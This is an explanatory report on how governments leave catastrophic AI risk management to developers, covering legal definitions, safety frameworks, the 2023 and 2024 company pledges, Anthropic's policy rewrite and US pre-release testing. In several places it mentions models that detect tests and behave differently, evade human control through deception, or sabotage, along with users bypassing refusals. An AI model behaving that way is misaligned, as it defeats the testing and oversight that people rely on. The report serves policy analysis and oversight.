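# Government reliance on AI companies to manage catastrophic risk

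## What it means to leave catastrophic AI risk to developers

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A small number of companies, called developers, train them. Many governments accept that these models could cause or enable mass death or comparable damage by helping someone build a weapon, attacking computer networks or escaping human control. The chance of such harm is usually called catastrophic risk. Most of the governments that acknowledge this risk still leave the main work of preventing the harm to developers.

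In the findings of Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), California's 2025 act on frontier AI, legislators warned of catastrophic risks from AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. They also wrote that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care" (*California SB 53 September 2025*, in AGORA, 2025, an archive of AI laws and policies). Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, found that a US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and SB 53 all place obligations on developers concerning loss of control, the most speculative of these dangers.

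The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage the risks of general-purpose AI were voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of them legal requirements. Governments started this series of reports after the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisers. According to the report, developers know what data went into a model, what safety problems came up in training and how the model did on internal tests, while outsiders mostly do not. But the report also notes that many of the possible harms would fall on people who are neither a developer's customers nor its shareholders, and that a company that delays a model for more testing may lose business to one that does not.

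### What counts as catastrophic

Officials have no common definition of catastrophic risk. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, but their glossary has no entry for "catastrophic risk". They instead use the term "emerging risks" for those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and they include cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control among them. They define loss of control as one or more AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

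California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in one incident. The model must also have done one of the following: given expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon; acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it; or evaded the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes harm from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

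Under this definition, damage that builds up over many small incidents does not count, however large the total. A hacker who steers a model step by step through an attack on a power grid seems to fall outside the cyberattack clause, because a human was in charge throughout. The legislators put a number on severity but not on how likely a harm must be to count as "foreseeable and material," so the definition leaves open how improbable an incident with 51 deaths must be before a company may accept the risk.

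The EU AI Act uses a different term, "systemic risk", and sets no minimum death toll. It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of firms that build on a model. The Act gives examples, such as models that copy themselves or train other models, and an event that sets off a chain reaction across a whole city. The code of practice that accompanies the Act is more concrete. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, every company under the code's safety chapter must assess four risks: CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful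 manipulation. The first three correspond roughly to California's list, which does not include manipulation.

The term "systemic risk" can also confuse readers who compare these documents. Bengio and colleagues use it for the effects of widespread AI use on society, such as lost jobs or weakened human judgement, and they note that the EU uses it differently. The EU's meaning is much closer to catastrophic risk, but broader, because it includes risks to fundamental rights.

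Researchers often have far larger events in mind than legislators do. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global order, as an example of catastrophe. Three million deaths is sixty thousand times California's figure. A company that builds its safeguards around the larger event could overlook incidents that California's law treats as catastrophic, and two people who agree that "catastrophic risk is low" may be talking about events of very different sizes.

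### The tasks of managing the risk

Managing catastrophic AI risk involves several tasks, which different people can do. Bengio and colleagues group the work into identifying, analysing, mitigating and governing risk. The table divides it more finely to make it easier to see who does what, and lists a difficulty that Bengio and colleagues report for each task.

| Task | What the work consists of | A known difficulty |
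|---|---|---|
| Naming risks | Listing the ways a model could do harm and tracing the steps from model to victim | Nobody can foresee every way in which a general-purpose model may fail |
| Setting thresholds | Fixing the point at which stronger safeguards, or a halt, become necessary | Companies rarely state risk limits as numbers, as aviation and nuclear power do |
| Testing | Measuring dangerous skills and attacking the model on purpose to find weaknesses | Some models can tell a test from real use and behave differently |
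| Applying safeguards | Training the model to refuse, filtering its answers, vetting users, guarding against theft | Users still get round refusals by rephrasing a request or splitting it up |
| Deciding on release | Judging the remaining risk and choosing whether, when and to whom to offer the model | Delay can cost market share |
| Reporting incidents | Recording cases of harm and telling others about them | Few reports exist, so nobody knows how well the safeguards work |
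| Checking compliance | Comparing what a company did with what it promised or what the law requires | Standardised external audits do not exist, and public information is thin |

Most of these tasks require technical skill. Setting thresholds also requires deciding how much danger to strangers is tolerable in return for a product's benefits. Legislatures and regulators make such decisions for aircraft and power stations. In frontier AI the developer usually decides, and Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for anyone else to validate the decision before release.

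Some companies decide how much risk to accept by looking at marginal risk, meaning the risk that a new model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. This is reasonable for a single release, but if each developer compares its model with those already on the market, total risk can rise through a series of small increases, none of which looks alarming to the company responsible for it.

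Companies still decide what level of risk is acceptable, even where they have legal duties. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code of practice that deals with systemic risk, a company writes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk. It must also describe whether, and through what process, input from outsiders, including governments, influences its decision to proceed. A company could apparently answer that outside input has no influence. SB 53 also leaves developers to define the thresholds.

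### How a safety framework works

Developers describe how they will handle most of these tasks in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. The core of a framework is a conditional promise. In their example, if a model can meaningfully help novices create and use CBRN weapons, the developer will tighten security, restrict access and monitor use in real time.

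Suppose a developer adopts that rule for biological weapons. Its staff first work out how a novice might try to make one and which steps a model could help with. They then need a way to measure "meaningful" help. One option is an uplift study, in which some volunteers attempt relevant tasks with the model, others attempt them with only the internet, and researchers compare how far each group gets. The capability threshold is the amount of help that the developer considers too dangerous without extra protection. Since a model may improve between rounds of testing, the developer can set a warning level somewhat below the threshold.

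If the model crosses the threshold set in the rule, the company adds the safeguards the rule requires. Engineers strengthen security for the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to obtain the whole model. They also filter questions and answers about dangerous pathogens and watch for users who keep trying to get this information. Staff then test the model again with the safeguards on and write up the remaining risk, sometimes as a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is acceptably safe for a given use. Executives decide whether to release the model only after these steps.

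Tests often fail to show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that further testing would put a new model over a threshold, so they applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. This is decent evidence that such rules can change what a company does, but weaker evidence that they would hold if they required something more expensive, such as not releasing the model. Frameworks also differ in their most severe measures, with some developers committing to pause development and others including deletion of the weights.

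Even a well-drafted rule leaves the developer much discretion. The developer decides what "meaningfully" means, how wide the margin below the threshold should be and which safeguards are enough. Unless a law or a contract prevents it, the developer can also rewrite the rule when a model approaches the threshold.

Company policies and official texts cover the same few risks partly because people writing one consult the other. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, based its sample framework for an imaginary developer mainly on a draft of the EU code. The framework sets out which risks the developer will not accept and how it will detect and reduce them, and it uses the EU's four risks. California's legislators, in turn, drew on company practice. They noted that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, found the reporting uneven, and required large developers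 to publish them.

### From self-regulation to licensing

A safety framework alone shows little about who is in charge. A company may publish one by choice, and the first companies to do so, starting in 2023, had no legal duty to. If the developer chooses the safeguards for its own models, assesses their risk and decides whether to release them, the arrangement is self-management. The older term, self-regulation, can mean the same thing, but in other industries it often means that an independent body sets standards for its members and checks whether they follow them.

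Governments can ask for promises without passing a law. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers signed commitments to publish safety frameworks. Breaking a negotiated pledge carries no fine, but the public can cite its text against the company later, and a government that publicly asked for the pledge has some reason to notice a breach.

Co-regulation adds a legal requirement that the company manage its risk, and a public body can check compliance and enforce it. Companies may still write most of the content of their frameworks themselves, as they can in the EU and California, so how well co-regulation works depends heavily on whether officials have the staff and access to find out when a framework is poor or a company ignores it.

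Under licensing, a company may not sell a product until a public authority approves it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licenses AI medical devices this way and had authorised more than 1,250 by early 2025. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) assesses six arrangements for overseeing AI on the same questions, including the FDA's, the EU AI Act, testing by the UK's AI safety institute and the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. It rates the FDA's accountability "strong" because manufacturers submit evidence before sale, committees and Congress can question decisions, and the agency can order recalls or withdraw an authorisation. The voluntary commitments had the weakest institutional design of the six, although in practice they govern the most capable models.

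The comparison is useful, but it does not prove that licensing would work for frontier AI. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and most of the FDA's devices are narrow systems whose performance reviewers can still assess. A frontier model that recognises a test and adjusts its behaviour would be harder for any licensing authority to assess. Rost concedes that the six cases cannot show whether weak design or the difficulty of the technology explains the poor results at the frontier.

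Voluntary testing by government falls outside this range, though people often mistake it for self-regulation. Under self-regulation, industry sets the standard and judges conduct against it, whereas in voluntary testing a public body examines the model. That body is often an AI safety institute, which studies frontier models but usually has no power to block them. The state thus takes over part of one task. The developer still chooses whether to hand over the model, in which version and for how long, and makes the decision on release, so officials may learn that a model is dangerous and have no legal means of acting on it.

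BBB National Programs (2026) made a similar distinction in *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability*, a response to a US executive order that invited developers to give the government brief access to models before release. It argued that review lets developers and the government exchange information, but accountability also needs standards, transparency, independent evaluation and a way to compare conduct with commitments. The organisation runs self-regulation schemes in other industries, so it has an interest in recommending them, but the distinction is sound whether or not self-regulation is the right remedy. Rost, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, breaks accountability into information about conduct, a forum that can demand reasons, and a body that can impose consequences. Voluntary testing supplies some of the information, but not the forum or the consequences.

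Labels such as "voluntary" or "regulated" therefore hide most of what matters. Five questions bring it out, and within one country the answers can point to different parties:

1. Who sets the acceptable level of risk? A legislature may fix how severe a harm must be to count and still leave the developer to decide how likely is too likely.
2. Who tests the model? A government team with a few days' access to a nearly finished model is in a different position from company staff who can test throughout training.
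3. Who decides on release? An official may have a veto, a right to advance notice, or no part in the decision.
4. Who checks? Testing examines the model, while checking examines the company: whether it ran the tests it promised, kept the safeguards switched on and reported what went wrong. A regulator can do this, or an external auditor, an organisation outside the company that verifies its safety controls.
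5. Who can compel a change? A public body may be able to fine a company, delay a release or order a model off the market. Without such a power, a government that discovers a failure can only ask the developer to correct it.

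## Company pledges to governments in 2023 and 2024, and how far they were kept

### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 President Biden hosted seven AI companies at the White House and announced that they had agreed to eight voluntary commitments. The seven were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 16.

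Four of the commitments bear most directly on catastrophic risk. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies pledged to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, for dangers in areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity. They also pledged to share information on managing risks, including attempts to bypass safeguards, with one another and with governments and researchers. They would protect unreleased model weights against hackers and disloyal staff, and help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities. The other four commitments were to mark AI-generated content, report publicly on what each system can and cannot do, study societal risks such as discrimination, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

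A company could keep all eight pledges and still release a dangerous model. The signatories promised to test their models, but they did not agree on a result a model had to achieve or promise to withhold a model that did badly.

The scope was also narrow at first. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the July text applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. This excluded models already on sale and any new model from a company slightly behind the leaders. In September the White House changed the test to cover models more powerful than the signatory's own most advanced model. New models from companies behind the frontier could then qualify, but not if they only matched their maker's best existing model.

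Much of the language was vague. For example, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", advancing privacy and protecting children, but the three-page document gives no criteria for meeting any of these commitments.

Officials presented the pledges as a critical first step towards responsible AI, and said in the same announcement that the administration was drafting an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation. They had also consulted 20 other governments about the text. The companies said that they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Self-management was therefore meant to be temporary, and its success depended partly on whether those regulations arrived.

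### Executive Order 14110 and its revocation

Three months later, on 30 October 2023, the White House issued its *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023). Most of the order instructed federal agencies, but section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a large general-purpose model that performs well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make CBRN weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to stop people from using these abilities.

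Companies had to tell the government about three matters on a continuing basis:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they guarded them
- how the models had done in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done about the results

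There was no agreed way to measure a model's danger before training, so the order used computing power as a provisional trigger. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report the location and computing power of those clusters. At that capacity, a training run would take about twelve days to reach 10²⁶ operations.

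Under the July pledges, companies chose what to share with officials. The order made some of this sharing mandatory under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. But a developer that reported alarming test results could still release its model, because the reporting section set no standard for passing the tests and gave officials no power to delay a release.

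In July 2024 the White House announced that agencies had completed every task due within the first 270 days of the executive order. The results included draft guidelines from the US AI Safety Institute on preventing the misuse of dual-use models. In the same announcement, the White House welcomed Apple's signing of the voluntary commitments and described the order as building on them.

In January 2025, President Trump revoked the presidential order that imposed the reporting duty, which he could do without Congress. Wang and colleagues note that the voluntary commitments remained because nobody had withdrawn them. The Biden administration had planned to move from promises to law, but 18 months after the first companies signed, the mandatory part was gone and no official was in charge of checking the voluntary commitments.

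### What the companies could show by the end of 2024

The White House had set up no way to monitor the commitments, so outsiders had to work out whether companies were keeping them. Wang and colleagues made the most detailed attempt. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and applied them to all 16 signatories. A company earned a point only if, by 31 December 2024, it had published evidence that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers did not count press reports, leaks or outside analysis.

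Two of the researchers scored every item independently and gave a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 items. The whole team then discussed the other 117 and settled on a final score for each. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments, which often left trained readers with the same documents unable to tell whether a company had done what it promised.

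The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest with 13.3%. Scores also differed widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Main result in Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Testing before release | Only OpenAI and Anthropic documented tests in all the risk areas that the pledge names |
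| Sharing information | All 16 belonged to a forum for sharing, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that gave the US government non-public information |
| Protecting model weights | Eleven companies scored zero and none met all three indicators |
| Outside reports of vulnerabilities | The average was 34.4%, and eight companies scored zero |
| Marking AI-generated content | The average was 92.2%, partly because companies without audio or image models passed automatically |
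| Public reporting | All 16 reported what their models could do, and all but Apple listed inappropriate uses |
| Research on societal risks | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Society's greatest challenges | No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI |

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and only Anthropic disclosed a programme to detect threats from its own staff. Wang and colleagues give two averages for this commitment, 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. Only the lower one fits their other figures, because if eleven companies scored zero and the other five each missed at least one indicator, the average cannot exceed 20.8%.

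The table is more useful than the overall score for assessing catastrophic risk. In the rubric, a programme to train students counts as much as a test for biological weapons, so a company can earn many points without doing much about mass harm. Companies did best where disclosure also helps sell the product, as with a model's capabilities, and poorly on protecting model weights, work that customers rarely see.

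A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, but the company may still have acted. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish. A company with excellent security might reasonably hide the details from thieves and score zero as a result. Secrecy cannot explain all the zeros, though, because at least one company met each of the three security indicators and evidently thought it safe to say so. Some zeros also reflect pledges that did not suit the companies making them, since the White House asked companies that mostly do not develop models to protect model weights.

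The method could also be too generous. The evidence came from the companies themselves, and the researchers could not check whether a safeguard described in a document was running. They also gave credit for steps toward a pledge even when a company's other conduct worked against it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

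It is harder still to tell whether the pledges changed anything. The July 2023 signatories scored 69% on average and the September group 44.6%, though both had at least 15 months to act before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business already fitted the commitments better. If so, the companies with high scores are those that found it easy to sign. To measure any change, a government would need to know what each company was doing before it signed, and nobody collected that information. The researchers recommend that future signatories publish a report six months after making a commitment, describing the steps they took to meet each part of it.

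An earlier inquiry had similar findings. A year after the first seven companies signed, a journalist at *MIT Technology Review* asked them what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, she found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on information sharing and reporting. Her evidence, too, came largely from the companies.

### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

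The next round of pledges covered what a company should do when a model turns out to be too dangerous, which the White House text had left out. Sixteen organisations agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Nine of them had also made the White House pledges: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China.

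The signatories repeated most of the White House list and added a procedure for handling severe risks. Each organisation would define thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the organisation adequately reduced them. It would explain how it chose the thresholds, give examples of intolerable situations, and check how close its models were to the thresholds. It would say in advance how it planned to bring the risk back down. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the organisation would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

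Suppose a new model crosses a developer's risk threshold for biological weapons. The developer may still go ahead if it adds safeguards and judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. The promise to stop applies only if the developer itself concludes that no available safeguard is good enough.

Governments have a small part in this procedure. Companies should take advice on thresholds from trusted parties, including their home governments "as appropriate", and should explain how outsiders take part in assessing risk, "if at all". They may withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit, but should still share more with trusted bodies. The text also requires that it be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, which is demanding for a voluntary document. A company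 that writes only that it will avoid unacceptable harm has not met this requirement.

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the international scientific reports on AI safety, particularly praised the promise to halt models.

Each signatory also committed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next AI summit, which France hosted in February 2025. This deadline made at least one part of the pledge easy to check.

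Not all the signatories kept this promise. Anthropic had published the first such framework in September 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI, counted 11 other companies with similar ones by March 2026. Even if all 12 companies had signed at Seoul, four of the 16 original signatories would still have had no comparable framework a year after the deadline. The shortfall was larger across the full list, because more organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's page on the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024). Williams and Freund do not break their figure down by signatory, so it gives a minimum for the number of companies that broke the promise but does not identify them.

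The 12 frameworks are not all a result of the Seoul pledge, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had the beginnings of a framework before they promised to publish one. Anthropic (2026) says that the other two adopted policies broadly similar to its own within a few months of its first version. Companies that had no framework had more to do to keep the pledge, and the signatories that have not published one are in this group.

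### How Anthropic changed its own promise

A company can publish a framework on time and later change the promises in it. Anthropic's policy is the best-documented case, because the company keeps old versions online with notes on what changed.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The stricter ASL-3 was for models that could help people make biological weapons. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

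Anthropic made smaller changes well before 2026. In a review of its safety policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had completed one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It said that the delay had improved the tests and posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval to six months. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, it also narrowed that standard's security requirements so that they no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It argued that the relevant dangers did not depend much on the few employees who might be able to steal a model. Both changes may have been sensible, but in each case Anthropic itself decided to relax the standard it had to meet.

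Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low. The policy instead separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry.

Anthropic's promises for itself and its recommendations for the industry differ greatly for the most dangerous models. Anthropic promised protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 ones for models that could help a moderately resourced team make weapons far deadlier than COVID-19. It recommended that the industry adopt security at roughly Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Williams and Freund describe that level as protection against theft of the weights by state-level adversaries.

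Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving what it calls a "highly capable" model. For now, this means a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
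- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong case for safety. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither promise applies if even one close competitor is careless. Anthropic says a pause would do harm in roughly this situation, which it thinks is likely enough to prepare for.

Its main reason is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one company stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. According to Futurism, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that the company wouldn't help anyone by stopping training models.

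The Anthropic announcement also gives practical reasons. The company had expected its thresholds to show clearly when a model became dangerous, and had hoped to use that evidence to persuade governments and rivals to act. Instead, its models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, though the results were not enough to show that it was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Meanwhile, the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth. A single company might also be unable to implement some of the safeguards that the old policy implied for later models. RAND had described its highest level of security as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

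Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a somewhat different account in his own name. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that the political climate was not new and that the rewrite was mainly meant to correct design flaws. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to build the matching protections in that time without a pause that might last for years. He thought the old rules had pushed staff towards a few conspicuous security measures at the expense of ordinary ones, and had begun to distort the company's assessment of risk.

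Williams and Freund explain that this distortion could arise because a company has a reason not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so means an expensive upgrade or a pause. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much room there was for judgement. On 10 February 2026 the company announced that the model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. This does not prove that commercial pressure affected the decision, but an outsider would have found it very difficult to tell whether it did.

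Critics saw the change as a broken promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic was no longer committed to holding back a potentially unsafe model if someone else released one first, and asked why any other developer should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. The change came during a dispute with the US Department of Defense over a $200 million contract, although an unnamed source quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* said the timing was unrelated.

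Anthropic's defenders reply that the promise was never as firm as people thought. The first version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless rival. The second, from October 2024, broadened this to cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had committed to pausing even if its rivals did not, and that the company was responsible for that impression. A government that took the policy in 2024 as a reason to delay legislation would have relied on a commitment with an exception for the kind of problem most likely to arise.

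Williams and Freund at first opposed the change but came to accept it. They doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They also value the addition of a public list of safety goals and of regular Risk Reports, in which the company must assess the overall danger of its models, including some that it uses only internally. They still worry about losing the pressure that a pledge creates even when nobody expects the company to keep it to the letter. A developer that breaks a promise not to release a model invites scandal and perhaps regulation, while one that reports high risk and then carries on will attract less attention. They also worry that other companies, which copied Anthropic's framework when it was strict, may now copy the retreat without the added reporting.

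They also note that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. An early example came in October 2026. The company had aimed to find ways round its chemical and biological safeguards at least as effectively as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had built an automated system, compared the results with those of its bounties and met the goal nearly three months early. That may well be true, and the goal was specific enough to be worth setting, but Anthropic designed the test, ran it and judged the results itself.

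The rewrite also affects the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic had signed. Signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model above the threshold, with no exception for careless competitors. On a plain reading, a policy that lets the company proceed because others are doing so is weaker than that promise. But the text that the UK and Republic of Korea governments accepted allows signatories to change their approach, including on this point, as long as they publish the change and their reasons. Anthropic did both. It can therefore claim to have kept to the Seoul text while giving up much of what made it valuable, and the text gives no government a right to object.

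Anthropic and its critics agree more about the need for outside oversight than their dispute suggests. Karnofsky does not think that either the old or the new policy could keep risks low on a voluntary basis. Anthropic says in its policy that third-party oversight of all frontier developers, possibly through national regulation, is probably the best way to carry out its recommendations. Williams and Freund had complained that the company was not pressing for such rules as hard as it should, given its own argument. In November 2026 its chief executive partly met this objection by setting out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

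Anthropic has continued to revise the policy, reaching version 3.4 by July 2026. Version 3.1 made explicit that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Anthropic held back the general release of new advanced models in November 2026. Amodei described the accompanying six-week delay in training, whose start and length the company chose, as a proactive step.

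## United States, July 2025 to August 2026: voluntary testing before release

Days after revoking Executive Order 14110, President Trump ordered his staff to write a plan for keeping the United States ahead in AI. The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. It focuses mostly on faster permits for data centres, more exports and fewer rules. But the president's advisers on science, AI and national security, who signed it, also wrote that the most powerful systems may pose new national security risks "in the near future" through cyberattacks and through chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. They expected foreign adversaries to soon have capabilities like those of American models, so testing these models would help officials prepare.

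Their list does not include loss of human control. The signatories admitted that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, but they presented this mainly as an obstacle to using AI in defence and proposed research on it rather than rules.

### What the Action Plan asked of developers

The plan gave much of the work on frontier models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department.

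| Concern | What federal bodies would do | The developer's part |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction | CAISI would lead tests of frontier models, with help from agencies that know these fields | Work with CAISI as a partner |
| Models that nobody can fully explain or predict | DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would lead a research programme | None stated |
| Theft of AI technology | Defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies would help companies protect themselves | Cooperate |
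| AI failures in critical services | NIST would add AI to the standards and methods of incident response teams | Work with NIST on the standards |
| Dangerous pathogens made to order | Agencies would require institutions with federal research money to use DNA suppliers that screen orders and customers | None stated |

The plan does not require developers to submit models for testing, fix the problems testers find or delay a release. It also states that whether to release a model openly is "fundamentally up to the developer". That is a large decision to leave to a company, because once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot recall them or stop users from removing the safeguards.

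The White House was stricter about synthetic DNA. It wanted to enforce the screening requirement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation", so its officials understood the risk of relying on unchecked promises. It was also willing to set conditions for AI developers on subjects it considered important. Under the plan, agencies would buy large language models only from developers whose systems were free from "top-down ideological bias". The White House could have attached a similar condition about biological or cyber risk, but did not.

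CAISI has no power to issue regulations, as the law firm Steptoe noted in its analysis of the plan. Steptoe thought the evaluations might still lead to regulation if they exposed risks that existing regulators could address.

### The campaign against state laws

In the plan, the White House told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary AI funds, though it promised not to interfere with "prudent" state laws. Trump went further in December 2025 with the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so he also asked his advisers to recommend legislation for Congress to pass.

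The White House published its proposal on 20 March 2026. According to the summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), Congress would protect children who use AI, create no new regulatory body and override state AI laws. Depending on how much state law it overrode, such an act could have freed developers from state duties on catastrophic risk without putting any federal regulator in charge of that risk.

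### Claude Mythos and the testing agreements

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that appeared able to find security flaws in much of the world's software. The company judged it too dangerous for general release and gave access only to a small group of partners, such as banks and large technology companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, soon called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model's risks, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026). Nine months earlier, officials had described AI-enabled cyberattack as a risk of the near future.

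Anthropic had decided on its own to withhold the model and had chosen who could use it. The company was also in open conflict with the administration. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic challenged this in court.

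The government's first formal step after Mythos was to expand testing. On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI dated from August 2024, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, and it had renegotiated them to fit the new administration's priorities. Five of the main American developers had therefore agreed to let federal staff examine models before release.

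NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply a version with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure what the model can do and not just how well it refuses. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some tests can run in classified facilities.

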